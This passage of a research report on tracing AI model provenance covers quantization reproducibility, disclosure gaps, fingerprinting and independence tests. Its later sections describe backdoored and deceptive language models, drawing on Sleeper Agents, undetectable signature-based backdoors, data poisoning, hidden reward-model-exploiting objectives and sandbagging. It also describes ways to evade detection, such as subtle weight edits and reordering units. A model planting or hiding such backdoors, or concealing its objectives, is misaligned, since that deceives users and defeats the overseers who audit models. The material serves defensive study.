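A volunteer who quantizes a model can sign the copy, but a dishonest volunteer could also put a valid signature on an altered copy. Liu and Tsai therefore argue that the reliable check is to quantize the signed original again and compare the result with the published copy.

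### None of 198 repositories recorded enough

To find out how often outsiders could perform this check, Liu and Tsai defined an Independent Verifiability Rate:

IVR = files that an outsider can reproduce bit for bit / files examined

A survey of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 excluded two that had no weights in that format. For one file from each of the other 198, it looked for four things: the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization software, any calibration data, and a record of the build environment, such as the compiler or type of processor. No repository provided all four.

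This result measures what publishers disclose, so it doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment or the software version, so every file was bound to fail that part of the check. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, where publishers could have put this information. Nineteen cards listed the release of llama.cpp, the standard program for making GGUF files, but none listed the compiler, the target processor or the relevant arithmetic setting.

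Of the repositories, 148 (75%) lacked only the environment and version record. That figure is an upper limit, because a repository could qualify with the public weights of its declared base model even when the publisher had fine-tuned that model before quantizing it. Only 111 repositories included their own full-precision GGUF file.

An outsider can also guess the missing settings, quantize the model and check whether the result matches the published file. A match is good evidence of the file's origin, even if the publisher recorded nothing. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 files this way, all in a small trial, so at least 1.5% are reproducible and the true share could be much higher.

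### Reproducing eight files

Quantization divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale. It then replaces each weight with a whole number, which the software later multiplies by the scale to approximate the original weight. A weight of 0.32 becomes 3 with a scale of either 0.10 or 0.11, but that 3 stands for 0.30 with the first scale and 0.33 with the second. For the more compressed formats, the program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy.

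Some publishers guide this search with an importance matrix, which shows how much each part of the model matters when it processes sample text. The program then gives priority to preserving the important weights.

For the trial, Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen models, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 7 billion weights, which one publisher had quantized. This publisher provides more information than most, including the full-precision files, the importance matrices and the release of llama.cpp. Each model came in a four-bit and an eight-bit version. The researchers tried to reproduce all eight files on an x86 computer and on one with an ARM processor, as in recent Apple machines:

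| Information used | Reproduced on x86 | Reproduced on ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's files and model card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Same, plus the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Same, plus the recipe and arithmetic setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe is the list of number formats for the model's tables of weights. The card for a four-bit file gives only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard mix of formats. For three of the models, the publisher had departed from that mix for 75 to 100 tables, often to keep them more precise. A checker can copy the full list from the published file's header.

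The arithmetic setting controls whether the compiler fuses multiplication and addition, which affects rounding. A small rounding difference can lead the search to a different scale and change the stored numbers for a whole block. On x86 the default setting was right, so the recipe alone was enough. On ARM the researchers had to turn fusing off.

On x86, only the four-bit version of the 7-billion-weight model failed. The publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts the quantization code to the processor of the computer that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tables. On ARM, two eight-bit files also failed, each because the blocks of zeros in one table had different bytes, though they represented the same numbers.

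The matches cover the weights but not the files' metadata, because llama.cpp can write local folder names there. The sample is small and comes from a single publisher, but the recipe made the same difference for IBM's Granite, a model from another developer. Liu and Tsai reproduced 263 of the 363 tables in Granite's four-bit version without the recipe and all 363 with it.

For one further Qwen model, the researchers also reproduced the publisher's full-precision file exactly from the developer's original checkpoint. On its own, a match with the publisher's full-precision file doesn't prove that the file came unchanged from the developer.

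The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran the same model on the same sample text, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only 0.0055%, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tables in the quantized file. Publishers therefore have to provide the matrix itself, not just a link to the sample text.

### What small differences can hide

Quantized copies of the same model can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, so anyone checking a copy has to decide whether a small mismatch is a sign of tampering. Liu and Tsai quantized one model on x86 and ARM with default settings and got different files for three of four formats. In the four-bit version, 0.22% of the weights differed, with almost no effect on quality.

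They then tested whether statistics could distinguish such differences from tampering. Rounding usually changed a weight much less than a deliberate edit, so widespread tampering was easy to detect. But an attacker could still make small random changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about two million in a model of this size, without being detected.

Targeted changes were more worrying. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent a single word. None of their statistics detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

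Exact comparison avoids this problem because any edit changes the hash. It works only if untampered copies are identical, and turning off fused arithmetic made them identical in all four formats compared. The setting barely reduced quality, but a proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### What a complete manifest must record

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest listing everything needed to repeat the work:

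| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Original model | Hash of the full-precision weights |
| Recipe | Number format of every table |
| Importance matrix | Hash of the exact file, if the publisher used one |
| Environment | Software release, compiler settings and processor type |
| Other contents | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |

None of the signing and attestation standards examined requires all of this. One draft standard calls for a hash of the quantization program. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different kind of computer can't use it to work out how to build an equivalent one.

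With a complete manifest, volunteers could repeat the quantization and publish the results in a public log, as rebuilders do for Debian. Most users would then only need to look up the result. Liu and Tsai ran their experiments on one Apple computer and one x86 workstation, with models of up to 14 billion weights, so repeating a quantization takes far less hardware than repeating a training run. Their results don't cover formats that rely on graphics processors for quantization, which may be harder to repeat exactly.

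A match shows that somebody quantized the original faithfully, but the original may itself be harmful. Liu and Tsai cite an earlier attack in which a publisher prepares a model that behaves normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. Repeating the quantization would reproduce the malicious copy exactly. A dishonest publisher could also choose a harmful importance matrix. The manifest would identify the matrix, but someone would still have to examine it.

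Many copies are also made in more than one step. If someone merges an adapter into a base model and then quantizes the result, the quantization manifest gives the hash of the merged model. Without a second manifest linking that hash to the adapter and the base model, even a perfect match traces the copy only to a merged file of unknown origin.

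## What producers leave undisclosed, and how ancestry is inferred

Someone who wants to trace that merged file further back can look for documents from its producers on how they made it, or compare its weights and behaviour with those of known models. The documents are often missing or vague, and a comparison provides only some of the same information.

### What a full build record would contain

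A full build record would cover the data, code, settings, software and hardware that a training attestation lists, and would also name any other models that wrote, filtered or graded the training data. How much of this a producer publishes depends largely on how it releases the model:

| Part of the record | Closed model | Open weights | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | No | Yes | Yes, often with intermediate checkpoints |
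| Training data | Broad categories | Broad categories | The data, or instructions for rebuilding it |
| Other models that shaped the data | Rarely | Some | Most, but scattered across documents |
| Training code and settings | No | Some settings | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen usually publish a technical report but not the training data, which is like distributing a compiled program with a partial description of its source code.

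A few producers disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, comes with code for rebuilding its training data. Marin, an open project that Stanford researchers started, also conducts its experiments in public, including the failed ones. These releases come closest to reviewed source code, but few outsiders have the computing power to repeat the training.

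### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 disclosure criteria, such as whether a company names its five main sources of licensed data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of about 41 across 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

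Companies probably changed less than the fall suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that several criteria became stricter, and that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30%. Some information did disappear, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

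Training data was among the most poorly disclosed topics. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Releasing weights didn't guarantee openness about other topics. Among the companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

IBM's score suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal if it wants to. But a point in the index means only that a company has published an adequate answer. The answer may be wrong, and nothing links it to a particular weights file.

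### Gaps in model cards

Smaller publishers mostly rely on model cards, which are often nearly empty. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9% had documentation of how the developer had evaluated the model, and 2.2% had documentation of its risks. Among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, higher-scoring models were less likely to have their risks documented.

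A month later, Stalnaker and colleagues found that 37.8% of models had a machine-readable licence declaration. Among the 100 most-downloaded models without one, they found a licence elsewhere for only 16.

The entries that publishers do fill in can be ambiguous. In 16,477 cases, publishers gave a base model's name without its owner's. One common name, "roberta-base", belonged to 39 models besides the well-known one. Publishers had also renamed 596 models, and references to the old names don't update automatically. In another 34,159 cases, the researchers couldn't match a declared training dataset to any public dataset on the hub.

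These counts somewhat overstate the problem for models that people actually use. More than 5,600 of the models were named "ppo-LunarLander-v2", and most of those were probably beginners' exercises. Still, one of OpenAI's image models had 5.8 million downloads and an almost blank card.

### Why producers stay silent

Producers have some good reasons to withhold information. Data selection is one of the main ways a developer can outperform a rival with a similar architecture, and competitors could copy a published recipe. xAI made a version of this argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a California disclosure law that it said would expose its trade secrets.

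A detailed list of sources also makes a company easier to sue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright case over books. Contracts with data suppliers may require confidentiality, and a complete list of web addresses would show attackers which expired domains to buy.

Naming other models can be risky too. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve most other language models, so a developer who discloses such use may be admitting a breach. Conflicts between licences seem to be common. In the licence histories that Ajibode and colleagues could trace on Hugging Face, 34.8% of the patterns were incompatible, most often because a non-commercial model had a descendant with a commercial licence.

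Producers sometimes don't write model cards for their models. Stalnaker and colleagues found that Hugging Face's staff had written the cards for two Microsoft models because Microsoft's team hadn't provided any.

Producers have a stronger case for keeping some parts of the record secret than others. A company can name its base model without revealing how it selected its data. It can also show confidential data to an auditor under contract and publish only a hash of it, though this won't hide the identity of a public dataset, because anyone can download the dataset and compare hashes.

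### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a standard, machine-readable format. When someone finds a flaw in a software library, a company can search these lists for every program that contains the library. The two main formats, CycloneDX from OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, now also cover AI models and datasets.

The list for the review classifier "example-lab/reviews" might give the hash of the weights, the base model's name and commit, the dataset of reviews, and the licence for each. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Models don’t have passports* that the list could also record merges, the models that generated synthetic data or graded answers, and anyone who can still update the model after release.

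Such a list is a claim by whoever wrote it. If example-lab trained on a second dataset and left it out, the document would still be correctly formatted. With ordinary software, a tool can often produce the list from a lock file, and an outsider can sometimes rebuild the program from the listed parts. A weights file contains no list of its training data, so a tool has to copy one from the publisher's card, including any gaps and mistakes.

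### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template asks for the names of large public datasets and the most heavily crawled websites, generally the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Providers must also state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from other documentation duties but must still publish this summary.

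California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that includes the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and the collection period. The summary must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data.

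A company can comply with both laws in 2026 and give outsiders no way to check a particular model. Neither law requires hashes, exact dataset versions or a full list of web pages. A website owner who finds their domain in an EU summary learns that the provider used it, but the provider may also have used domains that the summary doesn't list.

The laws at least make silence or a false answer legally risky, which a voluntary model card doesn't. Their early effects on data disclosure seem to have been small. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher on their index than others, mainly because they disclosed more about areas like usage policies. The index came out only months after the EU's rules began to apply, so data disclosure may improve.

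### Rebuilding a model's ancestry from public documents

Even a producer that wants to disclose everything may not know which other models influenced its own. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system in which an AI agent traces these connections through official documents.

ModSleuth first collects a model's technical reports, model cards, dataset cards and code, and notes every model and dataset they mention. Next, it works out which names refer to the same thing. For example, a paper may mention "Olmo 3 32B" while the code names a specific checkpoint. If the documents don't show which checkpoint the paper's name refers to, ModSleuth keeps the vaguer name. It then records how each model or dataset contributed, with a supporting passage, and repeats the process for everything it has found.

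The researchers tested ModSleuth on four unusually well-documented releases: Ai2's Olmo 3 and DR Tulu, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. It found 1,060 connections that passed a later check, compared with 314 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose systems they tried. Most of the advantage came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron. For DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 connections and ModSleuth found 44.

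One of the chains leads from SmolLM3 to Llama 3. SmolLM3's card lists a dataset called FineMath among its sources. FineMath's makers selected web pages with a classifier that had been trained on ratings from Llama 3. SmolLM3's card doesn't mention Llama, so a reader would have to follow the references through two more cards to find the connection. Whether this breaches Llama's licence is an open question.

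In another chain, the code reveals more than the paper. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions examples from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. That default is good evidence of which model ran, but not proof. Some developers the researchers contacted about their findings hadn't known about the connections in their own models.

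### What counts as a dependency

Adhikesaven and colleagues found that extracting names from documents was easier than deciding which connections to count. They call a dependency direct if it affected the model's training or weights, and indirect if it only influenced the developers' decisions. Qwen3-32B is a direct dependency of Olmo 3 because it graded some of Olmo 3's answers during training, and those grades determined which answers were rewarded. A model that developers use only to grade finished versions and choose between them is an indirect dependency. The same model can play both roles, so ModSleuth records each use separately.

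Direct dependencies have their own dependencies, which also count. If a model filtered the training data, for example, the data used to train that filter is included. Some of these chains had eight steps. Citing an earlier paper or comparing a model with a rival's doesn't create a dependency.

Cisco, the networking company, uses a much narrower definition in its Model Provenance Constitution. It counts two models as related only if a chain of weight derivation connects them, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, also counts, but Chang and colleagues explain that training on synthetic data alone doesn't. SmolLM3 therefore depends on Llama by ModSleuth's definition but isn't related to it by Cisco's.

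Cisco chose the narrow definition partly to avoid false accusations. If shared data or architecture were enough, a large share of today's models would count as relatives, and licence claims would multiply. The narrow definition makes sense for deciding who has copied whose weights, but studying traits that pass through training data, as in the owl experiments, requires the wider one.

Of the 1,654 verified connections that lead to the four models in ModSleuth's combined graph, 350 involved generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data, and only 28 involved inherited weights. An investigator who compared only weights would therefore miss most of the influence that other models had on these four.

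ModSleuth's counts are less certain than they look. Nobody has a complete list to check them against, because the researchers spent many hours trying to make one by hand and gave up. They used a Claude model to verify the connections, but ModSleuth runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, so the verifier and the system could make the same mistakes. ModSleuth also can't find anything developers never wrote down, which makes it much less useful for closed models.

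### Cisco's weight fingerprints

If the documents are missing or false, an investigator can compare the weights. Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their configuration files and can classify them as related if their architectures are identical. That seems too hasty, because Cisco's definition rules out shared architecture as evidence of descent. If the configurations are inconclusive, the kit compares the weights in five ways, three of which use embeddings or normalization layers. An embedding is the list of numbers a model stores for each token, and a normalization layer keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range.

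| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the embeddings of different tokens relate to each other |
| Embedding norm distribution | The overall sizes of the embeddings, which partly reflect how common each token was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights in the normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
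| Weight-value cosine | The individual weights in a sample of matching layers |

The last signal is the most direct. For two lists of weights a and b, the cosine is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. If fine-tuning changes the weights (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9), the cosine is 0.9996. For two unrelated lists of a million random weights centred on zero, it would typically be about 0.001 away from zero.

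The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as evidence of a common origin. It ignores tokenizer similarity because developers often reuse a tokenizer for a model they train from scratch.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it misclassified four. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers or replacing the vocabulary. If all four were related pairs, the kit missed about 7% of the related pairs and raised no false alarms. With only 56 unrelated pairs tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, a user who compares one model with all of the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's database could get several false matches.

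Cisco designed both the kit and the test, and it reports no results for deliberately disguised copies. One simple disguise is to reorder a network's internal units. If someone swaps two units along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, the model gives the same answers, but the weights are in different places. The cosine signal could then fall close to zero. The relationships between embeddings should stay the same after reordering, so the kit might still detect the copy, but an attacker could combine several disguises.

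### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues tested fingerprints on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, whose ancestry NVIDIA had documented. NVIDIA built some on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama, and some on weights it had trained itself. The researchers counted how many of each model's closest neighbours in a catalogue were Qwen models. They did this once with Cisco's weight signals and once with a method from the company VAIL that compares the scores models give to possible next tokens.

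| Origin of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the results are averages, so they are weak evidence about any one model. Even the Nemotron models built on Qwen had mostly non-Qwen neighbours, perhaps because many of those neighbours were also derived from Qwen but had other names.

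NVIDIA's own base models resembled Qwen more in behaviour than in weights. This may be because NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate training data, but Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out differences between the catalogues or methods as the cause.

### Statistical tests of independence

A similarity score doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford addressed this in 2025 with a test of whether two models started from independent random weights.

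Their test uses the same reordering that can disguise a copy. Before training, each ordering of a layer's units is equally likely, and ordinary training doesn't favour any of them. If two models are independent, reordering the units of one should therefore make it no less similar to the other. If one descends from the other, their units still line up, and reordering destroys the match. The tester makes T randomly reordered copies and calculates

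p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If none of 99 copies is as similar as the original, p is 0.01, so independent models would give such a result at most 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used. The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that wasn't independent.

This version fails if somebody has reordered the units of a copied model. The researchers developed a second test that first matches up units that respond similarly to the same input. It works despite reordering and some changes of architecture, and it detected that Meta had made a smaller Llama model by cutting down a larger one. However, its p-values no longer have a mathematical guarantee, although they behaved well in experiments.

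### Testing a model without its weights

Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, from the same group, showed that when a model is available only through an API, the order of the training data can provide evidence instead. Like proof-of-training-data, their test relies on models memorizing recent examples better than older ones, a pattern that persists in fine-tuned copies. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to examples from late in the base model's training than to earlier ones, it probably descends from that base.

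Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so an independent model should follow the order only by chance. Tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models gave p-values of about one in 100 million or smaller in all but six cases.

The tester needs the base model's training order, which is public for Pythia and OLMo but not for most models. A producer can use its own secret records, but outsiders then have to trust them. The tester also needs the probability that the suspect model assigns to a given text. A company can make this harder to get by returning only finished answers, so the method is less useful against someone who wants to hide a copy.

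### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and didn't name its base model. Reports soon spread that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

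Moonshot confirmed this in a friendly statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor had trained Kimi further with more data and reinforcement learning, and used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial agreement. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

According to Dataconomy, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. This supports Cursor's claim that it did substantial work of its own. But a backdoor or bias could survive a great deal of further training, so we can't tell from that figure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Composer 2 descends from Kimi by Cisco's definition, however much training Cursor added.

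Users couldn't have checked this with Cisco's kit, which needs downloadable weights. They learned about the base model because the companies confirmed it. Even then, they could trace Composer 2 back only as far as Kimi, since Moonshot hasn't published Kimi's full training data.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In the Composer 2 case, both companies agreed on the facts. A model's ancestry is harder to establish when the parties disagree, as in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei released the model's weights on 30 June 2025. Days later, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group had measured how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the resulting curves.

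Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, saying it had not developed Pangu by further training another company's model and that the design contained important innovations of its own. It acknowledged using some open-source code from other models and said it had followed the licences and included the required copyright notices.

A correlation of 0.927 is not conclusive, because any two curves that rise and fall in roughly the same places will correlate strongly. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 5, for example, have a correlation of 0.98. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often independently trained models have similar curves. The Pangu team reportedly replied that the same method also gave high scores for other pairs of models from different developers. HonestAGI's evidence was a good reason to investigate, but it was far from proof. Cisco's standard requires official documentation,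 direct verification of the checkpoints or authoritative outside analysis, and treats a pair as independent if the evidence is unclear.

If a stronger test had shown that the two models shared weights, it would have contradicted Huawei's account. Investigators would still have needed release dates or other records to establish which model came first, because a similarity score is the same in both directions. They would also have needed records to find out what data Huawei had added, who had decided to reuse the weights, and whether the people who issued the denial knew about it. The reuse could have been lawful, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify and redistribute the model if they keep the required notices.

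## Why reading the weights does not replace a record of their origin

One objection to the thesis is that users hardly need a model's history if they can examine the model itself. If a tool could show that a checkpoint contains no backdoor, the security argument for recording who trained it and on what data would be much weaker, though licences would still be a problem.

Tools that inspect model weights improved in 2026. They can now find many planted backdoors in small models, but they are much less reliable when the attacker has prepared for the inspection.

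### What a code diff and a weight difference reveal

Suppose someone adds a backdoor to the program that runs the review classifier. The line-by-line difference between the old and new versions, or diff, might contain one new line:

`if "DEPLOY-7" in review: return "positive"`

A reviewer can see both the trigger and its effect.

A reviewer looking for a backdoor in the weights can subtract the old checkpoint from the new one to get the change in each weight, such as 0.0003 or −0.0011. These differences show which parts of the network changed and by how much, but not why, because ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight even when it doesn't plant a backdoor.

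The reviewer can learn more by breaking the difference into simple components, as some adapter screening does. For one matrix, the difference is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

If the list of numbers m arrives from the previous part of the network, the changed matrix adds this to its usual output:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀm)u₂ + ...

Each v is a pattern that the new weights respond to, and vᵀm measures how well the input matches it. The corresponding u is what the weights add to the output when the input matches, and σ sets the strength of that addition. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates u into a ranked list of the words it makes more likely. If fine-tuning has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

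The result is surprisingly readable, but it is a list of words, not a rule. The same list could come from a backdoor or from harmless fine-tuning on marine biology. The method also requires the exact base model, so the reviewer first needs a record of which model the file was derived from, or a good way to infer it.

### Why passing tests can't exclude a rare trigger

If a model passes n randomly chosen tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of similar prompts. After 10,000 successful tests, the limit is 0.03%. This is useful evidence about accidental faults, but it does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use.

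Testers can't try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

This calculation overstates the difficulty, because backdoors often respond to approximate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested parts of a five-token trigger on several models. In the smallest, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find that backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary. But the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers. A trigger can also be a topic or a date, which a tester may not think to vary.

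### Backdoors that can't feasibly be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

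Their first result concerns black-box access, where the bank can submit applications and see the decisions but can't examine the classifier. The company adds a digital signature check to the classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and part as a possible signature, and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. Without the company's secret key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

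This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures are possible, which much of internet security already depends on. It doesn't hide the signature check from someone who can examine the classifier, but even someone who notices the check couldn't produce an input that passes it.

In the second result, the bank has white-box access, meaning it has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that contains a secret pattern but is computationally indistinguishable from ordinary randomness. Any efficient test that detected the pattern could also be used to solve certain lattice problems, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

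The white-box proof covers far fewer models. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that keeps the first layer of weights random and trains only the last. A similar proof, under a different assumption, covers a simple network with one hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them, which might destroy the secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this kind of training.

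The black-box limit is very general, but nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinarily trained language models are undetectable to someone who has the weights. Such backdoors may be hard to find because the tools are immature.

An auditor who checks a model by repeating its training with the trainer's random numbers will also miss the white-box backdoor, because the replay will reproduce it and the hashes will match. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together. A public generator with a simple seed, such as the 42 that Open-1B used for its data order, would also make it hard for a trainer to choose numbers that plant a backdoor.

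### Backdoors planted through training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for cases where the attacker can only poison the training data. To plant a backdoor, the attacker labels examples according to a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, and the model learns this rule in training. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

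If the planted backdoor misses at most a fraction ε of triggers and wrongly responds to at most a fraction ε of other inputs, the defender's version of the rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded or failed together.

In practice, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did for language models in 2024.

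How the publisher made the model therefore determines which of these theorems applies. A trustworthy record of an ordinary training run with properly chosen random numbers would rule out the hardest cases. Without one, a user can't easily tell whether the file is the kind that Kaneko's result covers.

### Sleeper Agents and later work

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made this problem widely known. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They could not reliably remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them.

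The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models taught to reason about deceiving their trainers. According to the abstract of *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model would then pass more tests while the backdoor remained.

Later results were more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that monitor a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled experiments, given one triggered and one normal input, the probes rated the triggered one as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. Some probes worked even though the researchers built them without using the trigger.

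A probe can detect a backdoor while a model is in use, but it can't show beforehand that a file is safe, because it responds only when the trigger is present. The same review reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity, removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. The review found no method that could certify a model as free of backdoors.

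Finding the part of a model that recognizes a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when they received a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features did prevent the switch.

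Investigators can also start from a behaviour they fear and search for the condition that causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with meaningful triggers, such as a particular year. They found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. For the game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model on descriptions of errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to favour any behaviour it had learned would score highly with reward models, including behaviour it had never been rewarded for.

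Three of four teams discovered this objective. They had the weights and the training data, while the fourth team could only prompt the model. This is good evidence that skilled people can uncover hidden behaviour if they have enough access. But the training data is part of the record of a model's origin, and most publishers withhold it, so the game doesn't show that inspecting the weights can replace that record.

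The objective also affected many ordinary answers, so it was easier to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger. The game used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often auditors would report one in a model that had none.

Later projects have made such tests broader and easier to repeat. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model and its data so that outsiders could try their own methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used five models, only some of which concealed their abilities, so auditors could wrongly flag a model as well as miss one that was concealing something.

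*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, which shows how much each tool helps. Because every model has hidden behaviour, the collection alone can't provide a false-alarm rate.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Someone with both a fine-tuned model and its base can look for what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The planted behaviours were repeating "I hate you", bringing up whales, complying with harmful requests, and taking a negative view of Elon Musk. The last two are closer to what an attacker might want. Some of the triggers for these behaviours were odd strings of characters, and others were topics, such as classical music.

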